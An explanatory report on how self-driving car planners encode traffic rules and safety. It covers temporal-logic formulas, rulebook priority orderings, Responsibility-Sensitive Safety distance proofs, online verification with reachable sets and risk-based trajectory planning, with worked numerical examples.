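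Different weights then create a hierarchy. Gerdes and Thornton propose one modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. As in Goodall's example, the car gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else. It only has to recognise what kind of object is ahead, not estimate injuries.

But weights do not create a strict hierarchy. If the penalty is 1,000 per metre of missing clearance and 10 per metre over the centre line, the car will normally cross the line to protect the cyclist. But one centimetre of missing clearance carries the same penalty as a whole metre over the line, so the order can reverse when the clearance violation is very small. Making the weights more unequal reduces this problem but brings back the numerical trouble that Gerdes and Thornton wanted to avoid.

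### From a traffic rule to a formula

Before a planner can obey or rank a rule, someone has to define exactly when the car has broken it. Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events, so researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for words like "always" and "until". Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give this example:

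G (pedestrian on the road → (slow down U pedestrian on the pavement))

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". This basic version, called linear temporal logic, specifies only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as stopping within five seconds. Signal temporal logic also works with measured quantities and can give the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. For example, if the rule requires at least 1.5 metres between the car and a cyclist, a car that passes at 1.2 metres has a margin of −0.3 metres.

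German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can generally stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this rule into a formula in four steps. They collected the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the relevant court decisions, then restated the rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. Next they defined the elements it needs, such as "in the same lane", and finally they combined these into a formula. With shortened names, it is:

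G (same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬O[0, t] (cutting in ∧ P(¬cutting in)) → safe distance)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", O[0, t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A vehicle that is cutting in now but was not a moment ago has just begun to cut in. The formula requires a safe distance at all times, except during the first t seconds after another driver begins to cut in front. Without this exception, the car would break the rule whenever another driver cut in too closely. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules automatically against the recorded driving of more than 2,500 vehicles.

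The formula still leaves "safe distance" and t without values. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention doesn't define a safe distance either. If two cars are travelling at 100 km/h and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs only the distance it covers before its brakes engage. This is 28 metres with a reaction time of one second and 8 metres with 0.3 seconds. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the rear car at only 8, the rear car needs almost 10 metres more. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb as one source for such numbers. It sets the distance in metres at half the speedometer reading, which is 50 metres at this speed. A developer could defend any of these distances, from 8 to 50 metres, as "large enough".

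The word "generally" is harder to define because it stands for an open list of exceptions. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) therefore gives two versions of the rule. A car that meets the stricter version has certainly complied. The other version detects only definite violations, for instance by checking only vehicles that are outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 metres per second. The formulas leave cases between the two to a court. This shows uncertainty that a single threshold would hide, but the planner still has to choose a distance.

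An engineer can also put exceptions into the "if" part of a formula, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends. Manas and colleagues describe a system that bans crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle carefully. The software can then log the crossing as justified. But the exception would not cover passing a cyclist unless someone had thought to include cyclists.

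The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues found that researchers have mostly formalised parts of traffic codes, such as the rules for motorway driving or simple intersections. Formalising one country's full code and keeping it up to date is still daunting, and nobody has a reliable way to find every odd situation in which several obscure rules interact. Language models can process legal text directly, but their output sometimes includes made-up rules or gets exceptions wrong. In one safer approach, lawyers write rules in a restricted form of English, which a program translates into logic the same way every time. Even a complete translation would contain rules that conflict, and Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far cars should follow rules with different priorities.

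### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, designed a method for handling conflicts between rules at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

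The score determines how the car behaves when it has to break the rule. Suppose the score for a 45 km/h speed limit is 1 whenever the car goes faster and 0 otherwise. If a car has to exceed the limit briefly, its score is then 1 whether or not it slows down again. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car keeps the violation short, and if the developer multiplies this time by the excess speed, the car also stays closer to the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. Their definition doesn't forbid any outcome, because a moving car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

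A rulebook also ranks the rules by priority. One rule may rank above another, two may share a rank, or their order may be left open. Under this ranking, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the top rule decides, and each lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on all the rules above it.

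In the main example, a car approaching an obstacle has four possible trajectories. All scores except path length are simplified to 0 or 1.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: pass within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: pass over the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
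| d: take a longer path over the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and lane keeping and clearance are in between with no order between them. Trajectories b, c and d are then better than a because they get past the obstacle, even though they are longer. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But b and c can't be ranked against each other, because both get past the obstacle, b scores worse on clearance, and c scores worse on lane keeping. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator can leave undecided whatever it has no view on.

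Developers can complete the order with three operations. They can rank two rules whose order was open (priority refinement), merge rules that share a rank into one score (aggregation), or add a new rule below all the others (augmentation). Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, so the car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle. The reverse ranking gives c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both orders on the software of their test car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and the planned paths differed in the same way.

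A theorem in the paper proves that if x was strictly better than y before any of the three operations, it still is afterwards. In augmentation, for example, x already has a better score than y on at least one of the old rules. The new rule ranks below that one, so a bad score on the new rule cannot overturn the result.

A regulator could therefore write a short rulebook with the most important priorities and let manufacturers add the rest without changing the original preferences. But the theorem guarantees this only for rules added at the bottom. If a country later wants its own rule about cyclists to rank above comfort, it has to insert that rule higher up, which can change earlier results. The base rulebook should leave comfort out until such rules are in place. Aggregation can also bring back trade-offs between rules that share a rank, because their merged score may be a weighted sum.

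### The cyclist and the solid line

The table below applies the method to the cyclist example, on a road with a solid centre line and some oncoming traffic. The distances come from the lane described earlier, and the delays are illustrative.

| Option | Danger to oncoming traffic | Clearance missing from 1.5 m | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
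| Wait for a gap, then pass over the line | 0 | 0 | 1 m | 12 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pull out in front of an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1 m | 0 |

Suppose the two rules that protect people rank highest, with no order between them, followed by the solid-line rule and then the delay rule. The best option is to stay behind, and the second best is to wait for a gap. Squeezing past and pulling out are both worse, and the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. As with a hard constraint, no amount of delay can justify squeezing past.

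If delay ranks above the solid line, waiting for a gap becomes the best option, but the car would then cross a solid line to save one second. A developer can avoid this by adding a rule that scores only the delay beyond, say, 30 seconds and ranking it above the solid line, while ordinary delay stays at the bottom. Staying behind then scores 10 on the new rule and waiting for a gap scores 0, so the car waits for a gap and then passes.

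A legal exception can change which action the car chooses without changing how the rules are ranked. The Highway Code lets drivers cross the solid line to pass a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less when the road is clear, so crossing then scores zero. Delay alone then decides the choice, in favor of waiting for a gap. If a developer handled such exceptions by changing the ranking instead, the solid-line rule would have to rank lower everywhere, including on blind bends where it protects drivers.

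### Relaxing the lowest rules first

Steering a car is much harder than comparing a few trajectories in a table. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that looks for the best trajectory a realistic vehicle model can follow. The paper simplifies the rulebook so that any two rules either share a rank or have one ranked above the other.

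The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. It turns each one into a limit on steering and acceleration that keeps the car in a permitted region, for example far enough from a pedestrian. If it finds no solution, it relaxes the rules in the lowest rank, adds the size of the violation to the total it minimizes, and tries again. Next it relaxes the second-lowest rank alone, then the two lowest together, and so on up the ranking. It never relaxes the physical limits of the vehicle. Three ranks give eight combinations to try, and the dozen or so ranks that Censi and colleagues expected for a full set of traffic rules could give 4,096, although the controller stops at the first combination that gives a solution.

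Xiao and colleagues tested it in simulation with eight rules, giving clearance to pedestrians the highest priority and minimum speed the lowest. In one scene the car had to pass a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It could not satisfy every rule because the required clearances grow with speed. The controller slowed the car below the minimum speed, which satisfied all the other rules.

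In another scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. The controller again relaxed only the minimum-speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the best possible solution under the chosen priorities, but the researchers wrote that it "might not be a desirable behavior". They relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules as well, and the car then moved around the vehicle. The controller had worked correctly, but its designers noticed only when they saw the result that their priorities did not match what they wanted. Gerdes and Thornton's car with hard lane boundaries had stopped for the same reason.

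### When safety requires breaking a traffic rule

The law already has a way to resolve some of these conflicts. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases its priorities on American law, particularly the necessity defence. In Florida, for example, this defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent danger, had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and prevented more harm than they caused. A Texas court found that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

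They derive a set of principles from such sources. The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only to avoid or reduce an imminent collision, when no legal action would work and the harm would otherwise be greater. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules, but where a rule needs interpretation, it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving if this creates no unreasonable risk.

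The paper illustrates the principles with a pedestrian who suddenly steps in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. Braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car brakes as hard as it can in its own lane, even though it may hit the pedestrian.

Under the 2016 hierarchy of Gerdes and Thornton, the same car would swerve into the oncoming vehicle, because avoiding pedestrians ranks above avoiding vehicles. Gerdes is also an author of the later paper. The 2016 order protects the person who has no vehicle body around them, while the later order avoids involving someone who had no part in the emergency. The later order also treats all collisions as equally harmful, regardless of severity. This keeps the rule simple, but the car would risk killing a pedestrian to avoid a minor crash with a well-protected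 driver. An engineer can implement either order, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one.

The two papers also disagree about ordinary traffic law. D'Amato and colleagues reject treating it as a cost, partly because if cars strictly obey the law, legislators can change behaviour on the road by changing the law. They accept that strict obedience may slow traffic, and they want companies that consider a rule pointless to take it up with the regulator. Their car would stay behind the cyclist rather than cross an explicit solid line, because no collision is imminent. Where a state lets drivers cross the line to avoid an "obstruction", they would let the car pass a double-parked vehicle, but a developer would still have to decide whether a slow cyclist is an obstruction.

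### The price of a strict order

Under strict priority, the smallest improvement on a higher-priority rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Xiao and colleagues also used their method to judge hand-drawn trajectories, scoring each violation on a scale from 0 to 1. One trajectory came slightly too close to a moving vehicle (0.01) and went slightly out of its lane (0.025). The method rejected it in favour of one that kept enough clearance but had a slightly larger lane violation (0.028) and a speed far below the minimum (0.742).

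The method also rejects a trajectory if it can find another that is even slightly better on the same rule. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail too many trajectories, and suggest a "provisional pass" for borderline cases.

The problem becomes much worse if the top rule measures the probability of hitting someone. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same probability, so the top rule would decide nearly every case. Strict priority works in practice because most scores are zero over a wide range. A clearance rule that counts only distances below 1.5 metres treats passes at 1.6 and 2 metres as equal, so the other rules decide between them. Much of the ethical judgment therefore lies in the thresholds, where a reader of the priority list may not notice it. A planner that adds up weighted risks avoids these sudden jumps, but it allows enough convenience to outweigh some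 danger.

The order of the rules can also contain an unstated choice about whose interests count. In another test, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the crash would be faster. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits has an obvious reason to prefer the second order. There is also a moral argument for it, because the vehicle in the car's own lane was driving the wrong way.

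Censi and colleagues conclude that the priorities for safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after public discussion, not by engineers. Their software used about 15 rules in a limited area, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Although the public could reasonably debate a dozen priority levels, it could hardly debate the scores and thresholds of 200 rules.

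A planner that implements a rulebook correctly is guaranteed to choose the best-ranked trajectory among those it considers, according to the scores it calculates. If it never generates a trajectory that waits for a gap, it cannot choose one. The accuracy of the scores also depends on the car's perception and on its forecast of what the cyclist and the oncoming drivers will do. Even with perfect information, the best option may be a crash, because the ranking compares only the options that remain. Ruling out a crash requires a proof that the car never enters a situation in which every option leads to one.

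## What can be proved about a car that follows formal safety rules?

No planner can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with vehicles on every side. If one of them steers into it, the car has nowhere to go, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Developers can instead try to prove that the car never causes a crash. Mobileye does this with a set of safe distances and required reactions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Researchers in Munich do it by checking each planned trajectory against everything other road users may lawfully do, while the car is driving.

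### Five rules and a duty of care

Mobileye supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Its researchers started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others but leaves open what is reasonable. Their interpretation has five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another road user fails to give it.
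4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rules were meant to be ones that people would recognise as reasonable and that still let the car make progress. If the car could change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed, it would drive carefully but rarely be able to merge in heavy traffic.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" prefers a proof to road testing because demonstrating its safety target on the road would take about 30 billion miles. The target is one death in a billion hours, a thousandth of the paper's figure for human drivers.

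### The safe following distance

To keep the first rule, the car needs a gap that is long enough even if the lead car suddenly brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate this gap as:

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − w² / (2 × B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the lead car. The car behind takes time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, and the lead car brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

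Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and will brake at no less than 4 m/s². The lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10 metres at its current speed and another 0.4 metres if it is accelerating at its maximum rate. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The formula subtracts the 25 metres the lead car needs to stop, so the required gap is about 43 metres.

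The table shows how this gap changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 63 m |
| The car behind never accelerates during its response time | 35 m |
| The car behind always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The lead car can brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The lead car can stop instantly | 68 m |

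A manufacturer can measure how hard its own car brakes, but it has to assume how hard the car in front can brake. If it assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 10, a car following at 43 metres that brakes at only 4 will hit it at about 23 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would avoid the crash. The proof no longer applies in this case, although a car on a dry road could usually brake that hard, because the 4 m/s² minimum is a worst-case figure.

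Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what a driver may expect of others. They allow different values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads.

### Why a car that responds properly does not cause a crash

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the required distance. The car must then make a "proper response". During its response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than the assumed maximum. After that, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not start moving again.

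The proof is by induction, which means showing that the car begins safely and that each safe period leads to another. The car starts driving only when the gap is safe. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no crash, because two cars must get too close before they can touch. If the gap becomes too short, the car was at a safe distance just before, and the formula defines a safe distance as one from which the proper response avoids a crash. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill. From a standstill, the car waits for a safe gap before moving again, and the argument repeats for as long as it drives.

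The car makes this calculation separately for every other road user and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front, and the proof would fail.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for cars travelling one behind the other. The researchers modelled RSS in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proved that cars in the model never collide. They then converted the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and looked for cases where simulated cars moved differently from the model.

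RSS also defines fault, as a ban on causing collisions requires. Under this definition, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no crashes would occur if everyone responded properly. The definition still depends on custom, because each society decides where assertive driving ends and aggressive driving begins, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out.

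### Passing the cyclist under RSS

Cars also move sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance, which assumes that two road users first drift towards each other and then correct their course. A situation is dangerous only if both the lateral and the following distance are too short. A car behind a cyclist in the same lane has no lateral separation, so it has to keep a safe following distance. While passing, it has no following distance, so it has to keep a safe lateral distance instead.

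These distances can be small. Suppose the car and the cyclist accelerate sideways towards each other at 1 m/s² for the 0.5 seconds each takes to respond, then slow their sideways movement at the same rate. Each moves 25 centimetres sideways. With a final margin of 10 centimetres, the safe lateral distance is 60 centimetres, less than the German minimum of 1.5 metres. If the cyclist takes a full second to respond, the distance increases to 1.35 metres. RSS is meant to prevent contact, so a developer who also wants to avoid frightening the cyclist has to add a separate rule.

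RSS is much stricter about oncoming traffic. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must be able to stop before they meet, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose one car is overtaking and both are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 2 m/s², they need about 118 metres between them. If the overtaking car spends five seconds in the opposite lane, the two cars get 150 metres closer during the pass. The oncoming car must therefore be at least 268 metres away when the overtaking car pulls out.

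In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021), Harper, Chance and colleagues turned part of the British Highway Code's rule on the same manoeuvre, overtaking, into an automatic check. It tests whether the nearest oncoming vehicle is far enough away when the car starts to enter the other lane, and can run in simulation or on board. They consider such checks a complement to RSS, because the Highway Code also covers features such as roundabouts and crossings.

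### Checking a trajectory against all lawful behaviour

RSS gives the car a fixed response to danger. The Munich method, online verification, instead plans a specific escape manoeuvre every time the car plans its route. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the method's aim "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes a crash, whatever other people do within the traffic rules.

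Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a method in which the ordinary planner first proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verification software then computes a reachable set for each of them, containing every position that person or vehicle could lawfully occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. The Technical University of Munich's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* explains that the software keeps this calculation fast by using simplified models, which can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians, so the set still includes all the real possibilities.

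Next the software finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still escape without entering any reachable set. From there it plans a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop or swerving into a free lane. This trajectory must end where the car can remain safe indefinitely, for instance stopped in a permitted place. If the software finds one, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to the point where the fail-safe trajectory begins. Otherwise the car continues on the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe part if necessary.

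This proof is also by induction. The car starts from a standstill, where staying put is safe. In every later planning cycle, it either has a newly verified trajectory or continues with the previous one, so it always has a safe trajectory to follow.

The car may plan a path through a place where another vehicle might be in five seconds if it keeps a way to escape. For example, it may start to overtake a cyclist even if an oncoming car could accelerate and reach the place where the pass would end, as long as it can still drop back behind the cyclist. It checks again many times during the pass. If it reaches the last point where it can drop back and hasn't verified that the rest of the pass is safe, it drops back.

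Earlier versions of this approach covered a much shorter time. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), RSS and reachable sets then guaranteed that the car would not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. Requiring every fail-safe trajectory to end in a lasting safe state removes this time limit.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The same criticism applies to their own method, online verification, which assumes that others follow traffic rules. Its practical advantage is that it can check any trajectory, including one from a trained network.

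### Tests on a track and on recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series on a closed track. To make the test difficult, they wrote a planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side without reacting to obstacles. In one run, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. After seven seconds, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the foam car. In another run, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment, but all the moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated.

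*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) tests its method on traffic recorded around Munich. In one scene, the car had to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. The software kept a fail-safe stop at the junction available until a cyclist had passed, then verified the turn, which the car completed ahead of the oncoming traffic. Pek also tried a planner that ignored all other road users. The software still made the car wait before turning, for less than two seconds, although it had to brake at up to 6 m/s². These tests show that the method can correct a very bad planner, but not how other drivers would react to the car, because recorded road users do not respond to it.

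The calculations are fast enough for driving. In the track scenes that Pek and Althoff report in detail, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. In recorded urban traffic, prediction took an average of 20.1 milliseconds and fail-safe planning took 16.1. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about half a metre in the combined 36 milliseconds.

They also measured how often the method would intervene in ordinary driving. A person drove the BMW along a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times during the afternoon commute, and the software later checked the driver's choices. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and would have intervened in the other 101. Of these interventions, 47 were justified, including 26 where the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The other 54 were false alarms. Most occurred because the software did not yet include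 the right-of-way rules, and 14 occurred because the program that computes fail-safe trajectories found none. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs are about a model of the road. They apply to a real car if its perception is correct, other people stay within the assumed limits, and the car steers and brakes as its model predicts. The computers and brakes also have to work, which separate engineering standards cover.

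The assumptions about perception are the hardest to justify. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The software allows for measurement errors by giving each position and speed a range instead of a single value. In the BMW, it based these ranges on the standard deviation of each measurement. If a range extends one standard deviation either way and the errors are normally distributed, the true value lies outside it about a third of the time. A wider range would contain the true value more often, but it would also enlarge the reachable sets and make the car more cautious.

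Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to make dangerous perception errors rare by using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. They argue that developers could then validate perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This part of the argument is statistical, and it fails if the same fog or unusual object causes errors in both systems.

The model of the car is easier to check. Pek and Althoff simplify the car's motion and suggest enlarging obstacles to allow for steering errors, but they do not study this enlargement in detail. Pek reports that the weather on the track ranged from heavy rain to sunshine, which tested how well the car followed its fail-safe trajectories on a wet surface.

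In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for assumptions about how other road users behave. It lists the minimum that a safety model must assume in a set of common driving scenarios, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022). The assumptions concern the physical movement of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, such as how fast they might travel or how hard they might brake. A developer who uses RSS or reachable sets can therefore show that no required assumption is missing. An amendment, 2846a-2025, came from an IEEE project to cover more scenarios and road users.

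Two companies could consider the same list of assumptions and still disagree about the numerical values, such as how suddenly a cyclist may swerve. IEEE's recommended practice 3321 (2024) describes how developers can choose these values, update them as a scene changes, and validate them. But IEEE warns that following the practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The Munich track tests show how much depends on such a choice. Their settings assume that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. This covers brisk walkers but not a jogger at 10 km/h, who could leave the computed set within a second. A higher limit would include the jogger, but the car would then have to allow for every pedestrian on the pavement moving that fast wherever the traffic rules let them.

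### People the sensors cannot see

Under RSS, the car must assume that any hidden place could contain a road user moving at any speed that the developer or regulator has not classed as unreasonable. At a blind junction, for instance, it may assume an upper limit on a hidden car's speed, and must approach slowly enough to cope with any speed below that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a child behind a parked vehicle will not run into the road.

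A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 8.5 metres from 30 km/h and in 19 metres from 50 km/h. If a child runs out 12 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 38 km/h. RSS permits both speeds if the car is allowed to assume that hidden children stay where they are. RSS lets these assumptions vary from place to place, so a regulator could require the lower speed on residential streets by making cars allow for a child running out.

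A crash can also occur without anyone being responsible under the RSS definition. Suppose a car is following another at a proper distance when the lead car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind may be unable to stop or swerve before hitting that vehicle. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver ahead is not responsible either, because they were not involved in the crash.

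In research on reachable sets, Koschi (2020) developed predictions for both detected and undetected road users. As with RSS, the difficulty is that the developer must decide how fast an undetected person might be moving.

### People who break the rules

The guarantee of legal safety does not cover a driver who runs a red light. Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* reports the researchers' statement that the method works only if human drivers drive legally. The software can partly reduce this limitation by predicting a wider range of actions for a person who has started to break a rule and planning around them, although it may already be too late to avoid that person.

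In Pek's recordings, a pedestrian looks at his phone while walking along the pavement and then crosses in front of the car. Crossing in front of passing vehicles is unlawful under Pek's definition of legal safety, so the reachable set would normally leave it out. For this test, Pek removed that restriction before the man stepped into the road. The fail-safe trajectory then slowed the car in time, even with the planner that ignored other road users.

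Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove such restrictions. The proof would then apply only if that module recognises the distracted pedestrian early enough, and nobody has proved that it will. The developer could instead remove the restriction for all pedestrians, but the car would then have to be ready to stop for everyone near the kerb.

### How much caution is too much?

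Wider assumptions make the proof apply more often but slow the car down. In the RSS example, a car that allows for the lead car stopping instantly needs a gap of 68 metres instead of 43, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off in how hard the car should brake on a fail-safe trajectory. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead. The reachable sets then grow, and the car rejects more of its planned trajectories. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Harder braking would let the car drive more freely most of the time, but its emergency stops would be rougher.

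Several refinements are meant to reduce unnecessary caution or extend the proofs to more situations. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, lists work on safe swerves, on uncertain perception (PURSS) and on reducing risk before a situation becomes dangerous (RSS+). *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to cars with human drivers, with a different braking pattern that slows the car early. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every part of the planner that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory, which a separate component checks against worst-case behaviour. Lin and colleagues compute fail-safe trajectories alongside a language model's decisions, so the car still has a safe option when one of those decisions is bad.

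### Avoiding blame and preventing harm

Pek and Althoff point out that if a car with their software is in a collision, the company can show that somebody else broke a traffic rule. This would help an investigator, and help the company in court even more. But a pedestrian's injuries are just as serious when the crash was her own fault, and she may be a child or someone who misread the signal.

An example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrates the objection. A pedestrian is standing at a zebra crossing, facing a red light, while a car approaches on green. They say the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS for hitting her. RSS does not require the car to slow down beforehand, even if doing so slightly would delay its passenger by only a second.

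The car may rely on the red light because road users have to be able to trust one another to some extent. A driver who prepared for every possible violation could hardly pass a pavement with people on it. The fifth rule of RSS covers what the car owes to someone who has already made a mistake. If another road user has failed to respond properly and the car can avoid the crash, it must do so, provided that it stays within normal limits on acceleration and does not break its duties to anyone else. For example, if a vehicle drifts into the car's lane, the car must brake or move aside within those limits, even though it has priority.

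The fifth rule prevents the car from hitting a jaywalker it could easily avoid, but it has two gaps. It applies only once the situation is dangerous, so it doesn't require the car to slow down before the pedestrian steps out. It also covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision completely, so if the car cannot stop in time, the rule doesn't require it to brake to reduce the impact speed from 50 km/h to 20. A developer would have to add that requirement separately, for instance by including RSS in a rulebook with a rule that scores the severity of injuries.

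A planner that estimates risk can account for the pedestrian at the red light before she moves. It would slow down for her whenever the reduction in risk outweighed the one-second delay, unless the developer had chosen to give less weight to risks that people bring on themselves.

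## How can a planner share risk fairly among road users?

Like the car in Goodall's example, a car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one side to the other when it moves within its lane. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk to each person nearby and uses these estimates to choose a trajectory. The planner is designed to follow the EU expert group's recommendations. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the method in more detail and reports further tests.

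### How the planner chooses a trajectory

The planner generates possible trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different speeds. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do.

It then sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest contains those the car physically cannot follow, and the next contains those that lead to a predicted collision. The third contains those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid ones. The planner takes the highest level that isn't empty, calculates a cost for each trajectory in it, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. It repeats the whole process every tenth of a second.

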